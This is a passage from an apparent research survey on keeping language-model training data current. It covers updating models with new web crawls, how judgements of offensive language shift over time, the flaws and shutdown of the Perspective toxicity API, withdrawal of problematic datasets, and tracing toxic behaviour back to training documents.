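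Five of the six models improved on questions about events after their cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each possible answer equal weight. Five also improved on questions about events before the cutoff, where the average gain across all six was 0.027. When the team repeated the training of two models, the scores changed by up to 0.015, so the smaller individual gains could be due to chance.

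Training on new pages improved a model's recall of old events. This may be because only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. Common Crawl had visited the rest before, and some of those pages were unchanged, so the new text unintentionally repeated a good deal of old text.

The average gains combine answers that updating corrected with answers it made wrong. The largest gain was for OLMo2-7B. On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, the update changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong, a net gain of 12.2 percentage points. Across 191 comparisons with different models and settings, each additional answer corrected came with about 0.6 of an answer made wrong. Some of these changes are probably just different guesses, since a model that knows nothing will still get half of a balanced set of true-or-false questions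 right. Even so, when a company updates its model, some customers are likely to find that an answer that used to be right is now wrong.

General ability barely changed. Each model's average score on 13 standard tests stayed within 0.01 of the original, although one model lost 0.06 on a test of common sense.

This kind of update takes little compute. Six billion tokens is about 0.14% of the 4.2 trillion on which OLMo2-7B was first trained. Using the 40 billion tokens instead brought little or no extra benefit in the three models compared, and in the two models the team checked, most of the gain came in the first third of training. But Öncel and colleagues didn't train new models from scratch for comparison, so their results don't show how much more up to date a fully retrained model would have been.

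Some models also learned much less than others. The Llama models gained least on average, and they had been pretrained on the most text. The two smaller ones were trained on up to 9 trillion tokens and the largest on about 15 trillion, against roughly 2 to 4.2 trillion for the other models. The team suspects that a model becomes harder to change after training on a great deal of text for its size. If this is right, the common practice of training small models for a very long time makes them harder to keep current. The evidence is only a correlation across six models, and the largest Llama model didn't fit the pattern.

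Developers can make such an update reversible by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If they regret the new text, they can remove the addition. The team also tested this method and found that, with enough added parameters, it worked about as well as updating the whole model. However, the update is best applied before fine-tuning, so the developer may have to repeat the post-training. The new knowledge survived post-training in both models tested.

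TiC-LM found serious forgetting without replay, while this study found almost none on average. Accidental replay can't fully explain the difference, because Li and colleagues also left in pages that reappeared from one crawl to the next. The number of updates probably matters more. One update covering a little over a year may cause little forgetting, while 113 in a row could make the model gradually forget what it learned in 2013. Nobody in either study updated a large modern model many times and counted its answers, which is the test whose result a company would most want to know.

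### Training in date order

Developers usually shuffle their text, so a model may train on a page from 2024 before one from 2018. This seems to leave models' knowledge older than their cutoff dates. For *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (2026), Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues trained two 6-billion-parameter models on 2.5 trillion tokens each, one on shuffled crawls and the other on crawls in date order. They tested both on more than 7,000 questions whose answers change over time, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year.

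The shuffled model did best on older facts, perhaps because more pages repeat them. The ordered model did better on recent facts and, by the end of training, about as well on general tests. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the shuffled text covered 2020 to 2024 and the ordered text covered 2018 to 2025, and pages from 2025 may well repeat facts from 2024.

Date order may also make later updates easier. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on the invented life stories of at least 25,000 people who changed jobs and moved between cities. Models trained on the records in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact than models trained on them shuffled. But they were poor at recalling where somebody had worked in earlier years. That would be acceptable in a model that gives advice on current pensions, but a serious flaw in one used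 for historical research. Real text is also much messier than these records, and the largest model had only 682 million parameters.

### Adjusting a model without training it

In *TARDIS*, Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid retraining by using the same general technique as the steering of toxic language described earlier. They averaged a model's internal signals separately on text from the training period and text from the test period, then added a multiple of the difference to the signals while the model was running.

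In the best case accuracy rose by 19.2%, but the average gains were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.7% at naming a politician's party, and from 78.5% to 79.0% at naming a news publisher. For the publisher task, pushing the signals back towards the training period worked better, so a developer can't assume that they should be pushed towards a newer period. The main experiments used models with only 60 million parameters, and all the tasks involved choosing a category. A single shift of this kind may correct a model's estimate of which answers are common now, but it's hard to see how it could supply the name of a new prime minister or the text of a new tax law.

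### Accurate text can still be unacceptable

All these studies measure how well a model predicts text or answers questions. A model could name every basketball coach correctly and still describe disabled people with a word that most readers stopped accepting years ago. Its prediction error might even fall if it learned the insults now popular online. Replay complicates this further, because the old pages that preserve a model's mathematical ability also reflect the social norms of their time.

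A developer therefore can't use the figure of 0.41 points a year, or any of the others here, to decide how often to review a corpus for offensive language. To decide that, the developer would need readers' judgements of the same texts, collected several years apart.

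## How judgements of offensive language change, and the filters with them

A toxicity filter that deleted a web page in 2020 might keep the same page today for several reasons. A word on the page may have gained a new meaning, readers may now judge a word differently even though its meaning hasn't changed, or the developers may simply have changed the classifier. These changes call for different responses, but the filter's scores alone don't show which one occurred.

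### New meanings, new norms and new tools

"Queer" was mainly an insult for a long time. Many people now use it as a neutral or proud description of themselves, but it is still used as an insult too. In the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025), a survey of 1,501 adults in New Zealand, some respondents added "queer" to the list of words they would find unacceptable on air.

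Harmless words can also become insults. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) give "snowflake" and "karen" as typical examples in *HALTT*. They narrowed 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive words to 19 words that have both harmless and insulting senses. To check how people used these words, they searched newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. Newspaper editors kept most rude language out, so this collection shows harmless words turning into insults better than it shows the reverse.

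A term can become offensive while its meaning stays the same. "Mental retardation" was a formal medical and legal term in the United States for decades. In 2010 Congress passed Rosa's Law, which replaced it in federal health, education and labour laws with "intellectual disability", a term for the same condition. A filter that applies today's norms might delete an old court decision about special schools that a historian would need.

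| What changed | Example | What the curator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Queer" as a description of oneself | A classifier that reads the whole passage and has seen recent examples |
| Norm | "Mental retardation" in American law | New judgements from readers |
| Tool | A retrained toxicity classifier | Scores for all the text from one version of the tool |

### How far opinion moved in four years

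New Zealand's broadcasting regulator has surveyed attitudes to offensive language since 1999, asking about many of the same words each time. The table shows the percentage of people familiar with each word who find it totally unacceptable in every kind of broadcast.

| Word or phrase | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Jesus Fucking Christ" | 46% | 53% |
| "Retard" | 45% | 51% |
| "Spastic" | 43% | 49% |
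| "Fuck" | 37% | 38% |
| "Mental" | 26% | 20% |

Of the 26 words in both surveys, 15 became less acceptable and only "mental" became more acceptable. A filter that deleted every word at least half the public found totally unacceptable in 2021 would have been wrong about three of the 26 by 2025: "retard", "mother fucker" and the blasphemy in the table. Even that count is uncertain, because each survey has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Judgements about words near the threshold can go out of date much sooner than judgements about words far from it.

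Norms don't always move in one direction. The share of people who totally rejected one blasphemous expression fell from 64% in 2013 to 46% in 2021, then rose again. The chief executive of the Broadcasting Standards Authority recalls in *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted* that the word "bugger" in a vehicle advertisement caused national outrage around 1999. Attitudes then softened for years, but the latest survey found that the trend had partly reversed. An old filter can therefore be too strict about some words and too lenient about others.

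Setting seems to affect these judgements more than a few years do. On a looser measure, which also counts "fairly unacceptable", the average for all the words was 75% for a breakfast radio host and 56% for a late-evening comedian. That 19-point gap is larger than the change for any word in the survey over four years, which was at most nine points.

The survey is an imperfect measure of norms. NielsenIQ ran the 2021 survey for the Authority and Verian ran the 2025 one, which may have affected the results. People also judged the words in isolation. Someone who takes "mental" as slang for "wild" may find it more acceptable than someone who takes it as an insult to people with an illness, so some of that word's six-point change could reflect a change in meaning.

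### Whether old text fixes old values in place

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that social movements deliberately change language to challenge the usual account of events. A model trained before such a change keeps producing the older account, a problem they call "value-lock". Their main example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's volunteers covered more shootings of Black people, covered them sooner, and created and updated articles about earlier shootings. A model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia would lack the later events and the later understanding of earlier ones.

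Adding new text may not be enough. A movement that the press ignores leaves little text, and a small amount of new writing can have little effect in a huge corpus. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough. They thought fine-tuning might help, but only if somebody found suitable text and checked that the model had learned the new view. Filters can make the problem worse by deleting pages in which people describe themselves with a former slur.

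Rogers points out that a model's wording can spread to its readers. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) adds that this can create a feedback loop, because the next model may learn from what those readers write. The older norm then becomes harder to change.

The best reply is that a model learns how people wrote in many periods, and developers can choose among those ways of writing during post-training, which they can cheaply repeat when norms change. Present-day models are trained on many old books, yet they often make the opposite mistake. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that they may bring current norms into historical settings. Franzese and colleagues had the same worry about using a language model to trace changes in meaning, because such models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive.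 At one stage, they therefore hid each word and showed the model only its dictionary definitions.

The evidence partly supports both sides. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. On questions with missing phrases or sentences, a model trained only on text from before 1931 gave the highest probability to the right answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same family and size trained on web text. The choice of corpus clearly affects which words a model treats as most probable. But when the models wrote their own answers, modern commercial models did better than the historical ones, although none was fully convincing.

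Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, tested a more recent change of norm by measuring how readily nine models used gender-neutral words, such as "congressperson" or "they" for one person. When asked for "correct" or "natural" language, the models used singular "they" in a way that most resembled their use of it when told to sound conservative. Asking for inclusive language made gender-neutral words more likely. The models had learned the newer language but didn't use it by default, so a user had to know to ask for it. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may have different defaults.

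Post-training can also freeze a model's values. *ProgressGym* (2024) points out that the people who rate a model's answers have the moral blind spots of their time. A developer who trains on those ratings may replace the values of 2015 with those of 2026, and then leave them unchanged. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to updating models' norms than to updating their facts.

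Value-lock is therefore most likely in base models and in open-weight models that people keep using for years without updating. A company that maintains its product can avoid much of this problem, but it still needs dated examples because norms can reverse. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) describes a chatbot that tells someone to go out and meet their friends. This was good advice in 2019, but following it would have been illegal in most countries during part of the Covid-19 pandemic. It is good advice again now.

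### How Perspective scores a text

For most of the past decade, developers who wanted to filter or measure toxic text used Perspective API, a free online service from Google's Jigsaw. Jigsaw trained a classifier to predict how people had labelled online comments. The service opened in 2017, after a collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation, and later covered 18 languages.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with Jigsaw's Perspective API. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let labellers mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. The definition also assumes that toxicity drives people away, but in one experiment people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

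Perspective scores text without information about the speaker, the person addressed or the conversation. A slur gets the same score whether a stranger shouts it at someone or a member of the group uses it in a joke among friends. Perspective has often given high scores to text that quotes abuse in order to condemn it. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

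The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored samples of 2,000 tokens, or probably about 8,000 characters. If the limit applied at the time, their labels are based on only about the first sixteenth of each sample.

Nor does a score of 0.8 mean that 80% of readers would object. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a set of comments in which half were toxic, and toxic text is much rarer than that in most corpora. If s is the score, read as a probability for that balanced set, and b is the share of toxic text in the corpus, the chance that a document is toxic is

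(s × b) ÷ (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

For a score of 0.8 in a corpus where 4% of the text is toxic, this gives a probability of 0.032 ÷ 0.224, or about 14%, that the text is toxic. The calculation is generous to the scores, which Hartmann and colleagues say don't correspond reliably to any real quantity. If a threshold that works on a forum full of arguments is applied to an ordinary web crawl, most of the text it deletes could therefore be harmless.

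### The same prompts two and a half years later

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and didn't announce every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that many teams use to test models. Its makers had scored the prompts by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023.

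The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

They also rescored the existing output of 37 language models on HELM, a public leaderboard. The share scored as toxic changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because one model that moves up pushes others down. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%.

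It would be tempting to conclude that people had become more tolerant. But a score combines what readers think with the tool's error, so

change in score = change in readers' judgement + change in the tool's error

Rescoring a text shows how much its score has changed, but not why. If the score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, readers may have become less troubled by the text. Or 0.4 may have matched their judgement all along, and Jigsaw may have corrected an error of 0.3.

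Some of the largest changes were plainly corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Nobody had found these sentences offensive in 2020. Many of the largest increases were for prompts with compound or unusually spelled swear words, which the older version had probably failed to recognise.

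These extreme cases can't explain all 10,000 changes, however. Words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that became non-toxic. Jigsaw may have reduced a bias against sentences that mention race or sex, or the people who supplied newer labels may have had different norms.

The way the makers chose the prompts would also make scores fall. They took equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of the old toxicity score, although highly toxic sentences are rare on the web. Choosing so many high-scoring sentences meant choosing many that the old tool had overrated. A new version that made different mistakes would give many of these lower scores, even if it were no more accurate and no reader had changed their mind.

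Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it every time somebody adds a model to a leaderboard. If the scores for that set change, the scoring tool has changed, and all older results need rescoring. A developer could run the same check when adding new web pages to a filtered corpus.

### When one tool filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. The same error in Perspective can therefore affect both the text a model learns from and the score it later receives.

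Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, 90 of them abusive. A toxicity detection tool flags 100 documents, 60 of them abusive. A developer deletes all 100 and checks the remaining 900 with the same tool, which now flags nothing. Independent readers would find that 30 abusive documents remain and that 40 harmless ones were deleted. If many of those 40 were by gay writers or in African American English, the model would learn less about how those people write, and the toxicity score would not show it.

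The fall in toxic output that Longpre and colleagues measured after filtering has this weakness. A developer can avoid the circularity by having people judge a random sample of the output and of the deleted text. Using a different classifier is cheaper, but one trained on Jigsaw's labels helps less.

### How much readers disagree

People's judgements of the same text can change for reasons other than changing norms. In one project examined in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), the same group of people labelled tweets twice, three months apart, and saw the preceding tweets only the second time. The label changed for 12% of the tweets. In 31% of the cases the researchers examined, the context didn't seem to matter, so some of the changes were probably due to inconsistent labelling. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled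 three toxicity datasets and also found that the right label for a text can depend on its context.

Average ratings also depend on who does the rating. According to *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), people over 60 tend to find comments more offensive than middle-aged people do, and Black participants rated comments as more offensive than other racial groups did. Suppose older people give a comment an average rating of 3.0 and younger people 2.5. If the share of older raters rises from 20% to 50%, the overall average rises from 2.6 to 2.75, even though neither group's ratings have changed.

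Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of old comments from Jigsaw's public datasets on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. Regional averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the region around China to 1.19 in Arab countries. Giving raters a definition of offensive language reduced the differences between regions but did not remove them.

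The new ratings agreed only weakly with Jigsaw's original labels. The question had changed from toxicity to offensiveness and the raters came from different places, so the weak agreement isn't evidence that norms had changed.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 posts as hateful or not. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain disagreed on 16.3%, and Singapore and South Africa on 26%. Labelling some posts required local knowledge, such as recognising the name of a South African political party.

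Davani and colleagues' results suggest that nationality explains less than this seems to imply. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for regions. A majority of five people can easily change when one person is replaced by another. Lee and colleagues checked for this by comparing countries with randomly formed groups of raters, and found that the countries disagreed more than the random groups. Both teams therefore found a real effect of culture, but a developer who hires raters in several countries will still find much disagreement within each one.

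A corpus filter with a single threshold hides this disagreement. A post that half of readers find hateful might get the same score as one that everyone finds mildly rude. Keeping the individual ratings would let a children's publisher delete anything that a sizeable minority objects to, while a historian could ignore the ratings.

### Detectors tested on later posts

Several teams have tested whether programs that detect abuse get worse over time. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) found that programs for moderating newspaper comments became less accurate as their training examples aged. Programs trained on comments from before the pandemic did much worse on comments written during it. *ParsHate* (2026) reports that, in tests on Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022, training on examples from all the years gave steadier results.

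Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models, including Perspective, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. They measured how well each found hateful posts with a score called F1:

F1 = (2 × hits) ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

GPT-4o, the best model overall, caught 76% of hateful posts from 2017 but 60% of those from 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older associations, such as "gammon" meaning ham rather than a political insult.

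A change in the mix of posts could explain most of that fall. One small model scored zero at finding hateful posts in every year, possibly because it labelled every post harmless. If so, its scores on the harmless posts imply that hateful posts made up about 50% of the sample in 2017 and 29% in 2022.

Suppose that in every year a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100 posts from each year.

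| Year | Hateful posts | Hits | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 0.76 |
| 2022 | 29 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 21.3 | 0.63 |

The detector is equally good in both years, but its score falls by 0.13, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o. The tests on politicians' tweets had a similar problem.

In another test, the team replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent word that has the same meaning. Perspective's classification changed for only 3% of the sentences, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. New vocabulary may therefore be less of a problem for Perspective than lack of context.

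These tests mostly measure changes in what people write. If raters label posts from every year at about the same time, as seems likely for the Reddit posts, they apply the same norms to every post. A detector could then keep a perfect score even if public opinion about what is offensive changed completely.

### What closes with Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped accepting requests for larger quotas in February 2026 and is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

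No single tool takes its place. Hartmann and colleagues compare the main alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open, so anyone can keep a copy | Learned from Jigsaw's data and covers only seven languages |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free to use | OpenAI sets the categories and can change the model behind the same name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open weights, and users can write their own definition of harm | Results depend on the wording of the definition, which users may not record |

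Llama Guard and ShieldGemma seem the most useful when later uses are unknown, because a storyteller and a moderator could apply different written rules to the same corpus. A developer would have to save the exact model and rules to repeat the result.

After the closure, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to run Perspective on new text, and the versions from 2020 and 2023 are already unavailable. A developer who used it to filter a corpus in 2024 won't be able to apply the same filter to pages from 2027, so an apparent change in toxicity may come from the replacement tool. Researchers won't be able to check a published score unless somebody saved it, or test whether a deleted document would have passed the filter with one word changed.

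Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Anyone who can still obtain the original texts can score them with a new tool and see where the scores differ. Researchers can't tell from these scores which tool is right, who labelled the original comments, or what the labellers were thinking. For that, Jigsaw would have to release the models and its labelling records, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked.

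### How to measure a change in norms

To measure changes in judgement cleanly, researchers would start with a fixed set of passages, each with enough context to show who is speaking and to whom. They would ask a representative group of people how acceptable each passage is for a stated use, then ask a comparable group the same questions several years later. The later group would also judge newly written passages. The table gives invented figures for the share of passages that people find unacceptable.

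| | Passages from 2026 | Passages from 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in 2026 | 30% | Not possible |
| Raters in 2030 | 36% | 33% |

The change in norms raised the figure six points, from 30% to 36%, and the change in writing lowered it three points, from 36% to 33%. Someone who compared only the 2026 raters' judgements of 2026 text with the 2030 raters' judgements of 2030 text would see a three-point rise and miss both changes.

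The researchers should also ask people to explain the key word in each passage. If the explanations differ between the two surveys, the word's meaning has probably changed. Repeating some questions after a few weeks would show how often people give inconsistent answers. Following some of the same people for the full four years would distinguish those who changed their minds from younger adults who joined the population with different views.

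Finally, the researchers should run a saved copy of a classifier on the passages in both years. Its scores for the old passages can't change, so if the public version scores them differently, its makers have altered it.

With about 1,500 people in each survey, a change has to be about 3.5 points to stand out from chance. The rating for "retard" rose by six points in four years, or about 1.5 points a year, so an annual survey of this size would usually miss a change that small from one year to the next. Repeating the survey every three or four years would make more sense, with quicker checks on words that suddenly appear in the news.

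## Reviewing a dataset after it has been released

Feldman and colleagues want somebody to keep re-evaluating training text as language and norms change. A company can do this with a private corpus, at least until it trains a model on that corpus. Once it publishes the corpus, other people keep copies, build new datasets from them and train models that the publisher may never hear about. The best-documented cases involve image datasets, but publishers lose control of text in the same way.

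### Three collections that their makers cut or withdrew

ImageNet is a collection of 14.2 million labelled pictures. Its makers took the names of its 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database of English words. When they built it in 2009, they left out categories that WordNet marked as offensive or derogatory, but many offensive ones remained. For *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) had 12 graduate students check the 2,832 categories of people. The students flagged 1,593, some because they were slurs and others, such as religion or sexual orientation, because they could offend if a program applied them to a stranger's photograph. These categories held about 600,000 pictures, or 4% of the collection, and the team planned to remove them all.

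The removal had little effect on the subset of ImageNet that most researchers use, which has 1,000 categories and only three kinds of people (scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players). It also did not change any model already trained on the full collection. Yang and colleagues expected their list to become outdated, since they describe offensiveness as "constantly evolving", and they began adding a way for users of the website to report more categories.

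A second collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, also took its categories from WordNet. Its makers gathered the pictures automatically in 2008. In their audit, *Large image datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels. According to The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), MIT took the collection offline within days of hearing from a reporter. Its makers said there were too many pictures to check by hand and that, at 32 pixels square, people could hardly see what was in them. They asked everyone to delete their copies but could not force anyone to. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that labels can become outdated as norms change, so even a careful check in 2008 might not have stayed valid.

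CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures from the same collection, remains one of the most widely used datasets in machine learning. Its ten categories are animals and vehicles, so there is little reason to stop using it. If the withdrawal had covered every dataset derived from the collection, researchers would have lost a useful one.

The third case is LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, with captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit that made the list, withdrew it at once. LAION (2023) pointed out that it had published only links and had filtered them first.

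The repair took eight months. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada keep lists of hashes, which are short codes that identify a file without showing what is in it. In early 2023, LAION had computed a hash for every picture to stop anyone from swapping the pictures behind the links. It compared these hashes with about 16 million from the organisations and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. LAION (2024) explains how someone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the links that are no longer included. These include tens of millions of ordinary links, so the comparison doesn't show which ones were illegal.

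The figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only for images that those organisations knew about in July 2024, though LAION cites it as an upper bound that refutes higher estimates. Checking the dataset for images they discover later will require another comparison.

LAION also removed links to personal photographs of Australian and Brazilian children after Human Rights Watch (2024) found pictures of 720 children in the dataset. Human Rights Watch reports that people had already used the pictures to train models that produced sexually explicit fakes of other children, and removing the links did not change those models.

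### Datasets still in use after withdrawal

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured how well withdrawal works by reading 946 papers that cite three collections of pictures of people. Two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M (faces, from Microsoft) and DukeMTMC (taken from video of Duke University's campus), had been withdrawn by their makers in April 2019. In a one-in-five sample, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of the first and 73 of the second in papers published in 2020, including uses of derived datasets and models. Multiplying by five gives roughly 270 and 365 uses in the year after withdrawal. These estimates are low because the team couldn't find every derived dataset and didn't look at use outside published research.

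People could still get MS-Celeb-1M easily after Microsoft took it down. Full copies remained on file-sharing and archive sites, five derived datasets still contained its pictures, and 20 software repositories offered models trained on it. Microsoft had never clearly told people to stop using the dataset, and said it took it down because "the research challenge is over". The official pages and licences disappeared, so a researcher who found a copy might not know that anything was wrong with it.

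Restrictions on a dataset's use also did not always carry over to models trained on it. The MS-Celeb-1M licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found offered their models under licences that permit commercial use.

The third collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, shows that a dataset can become unsuitable without anyone changing it, a problem that a review looking only for offensive labels would miss. Researchers published it in 2007 to test face recognition, when the technology was too poor to sell. By 2010 the best program got only 84.5% of the comparisons right. The figure later reached 99.9%, and companies began to quote their scores in advertisements. Of the results on the dataset's website, 3 of the 38 from before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 from after 2016. In 2019 the makers added a warning that nobody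 should use the dataset to show that a product was fit for sale, partly because it included too few people from many groups.

Peng and colleagues also note that most people would have found ImageNet's slurs offensive in 2009, so changing norms can't explain the ten-year delay. They suggest that public concern had grown and that criticism of datasets had become easier to publish. If so, a flawed dataset can go unchecked for years because nobody has much to gain from checking it.

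### What recent audits found

Newer data shows the same pattern. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined CommonPool, a very large collection of web images for training models. The researchers checked 0.1% of it and found thousands of images with personal information, including identity documents and recognisable faces, according to *Major AI training data set contains millions of examples of personal data*, which beSpacific relayed from MIT Technology Review. They estimated that the full collection holds hundreds of millions of such images. Scaling up thousands of images from a 0.1% sample gives only millions, so the higher estimate presumably rests on other evidence as well.

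*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, June 2026) reports a check of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the website where most open training data is stored. Ayrey's company, which makes software for finding exposed passwords, scanned 187 million files and found 221,303 working passwords and access keys in 6,003 datasets. The company told Hugging Face about them before publishing.

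Access keys in a released dataset are an unusually easy problem to correct. The owner can cancel a key, which makes every copy useless, including any that a model has memorised. Checking is also easy, because a key either works or doesn't. Insults and images of children can't be cancelled this way, and no automatic test can settle whether a joke from 15 years ago is still acceptable.

### Why deleting text leaves the model unchanged

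Training mixes the effects of billions of documents together in a model's parameters, so deleting one document from the corpus afterwards doesn't reverse its effect. The developer has to train a new model without it, or train the old one further and hope the unwanted effect fades.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. *Apertus* (2025), which presents a family of open models from Swiss universities, describes how the team removed text from sites that had blocked popular AI crawlers, including pages collected as far back as 2013, before such crawlers existed. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept the same rule for the next version, *Apertus 1.5*, so an owner who opts out this year also removes older copies of the page from the training text.

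But the team started training Apertus 1.5 from the finished parameters of Apertus 1.0, which had learned from 15 trillion tokens. If a site opted out between the two versions, its pages are missing from the new text but still helped to set the parameters that the new model started with. The team leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the prediction task during training, which makes the model less likely to repeat a page word for word, though it can still keep the page's facts and attitudes.

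Deciding which pages to remove takes considerable judgement. For one collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues compared two rules. Excluding sites known to have opted out would have removed about 2% of the images, while keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were in their database would have removed about 96%. They chose the first rule. They couldn't apply either rule to some other collections because the makers had not recorded which page each image came from.

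An opt-out may not be the site owner's decision. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) identifies hosting companies that write an opt-out into every customer's robots.txt file unless the customer changes it. If a large host adopted this default, a rule like the one for Apertus could delete years of old pages from thousands of sites whose owners had never considered whether to opt out. A curator should therefore record whether each opt-out matches a hosting company's template.

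### Tracing a behaviour to the text behind it

A developer who discovers that a released model is abusive may want to know which documents taught it to be. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model once for each document. For a behaviour b and a document d,

influence of d on b = (direction that makes b more likely) · (push from d)

Both terms are lists with one number for each parameter. The first shows how changing each parameter would affect the chance of the behaviour. The second estimates how each parameter would change if the document were given more weight in training, with a correction for how the parameters affect one another. The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results.

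In an invented model with two parameters, the direction that makes insults more likely is (2, −1), meaning that raising the first parameter makes them more likely and raising the second makes them less likely. A forum post that pushes the parameters by (3, 1) has an influence of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so it makes insults more likely. A recipe that pushes them by (1, 3) has an influence of 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so it makes insults slightly less likely.

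Finding influential documents is of limited use. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, removed the documents that seemed to contribute most to toxic output, and retrained it. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Many documents had high influence scores because of common words and punctuation.

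The team then revised the method to subtract each document's influence on harmless output, score individual tokens instead of whole documents, and train the model to avoid the worst 2% of tokens instead of deleting them. They tested a billion-parameter model by generating 25 continuations of each unfinished sentence. The table shows how often at least one continuation was toxic, according to two classifiers.

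| Training method | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Toxic documents replaced with clean text | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| Model trained to avoid the worst tokens | 6.5% | 23.0% |

The team used the first classifier to choose its examples of toxic text, so the second column is probably the fairer test, though that classifier targets subtler abuse. The new method did best on both measures, but it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model's average uncertainty rose from the equivalent of choosing among about 19 equally likely tokens to choosing among 22.

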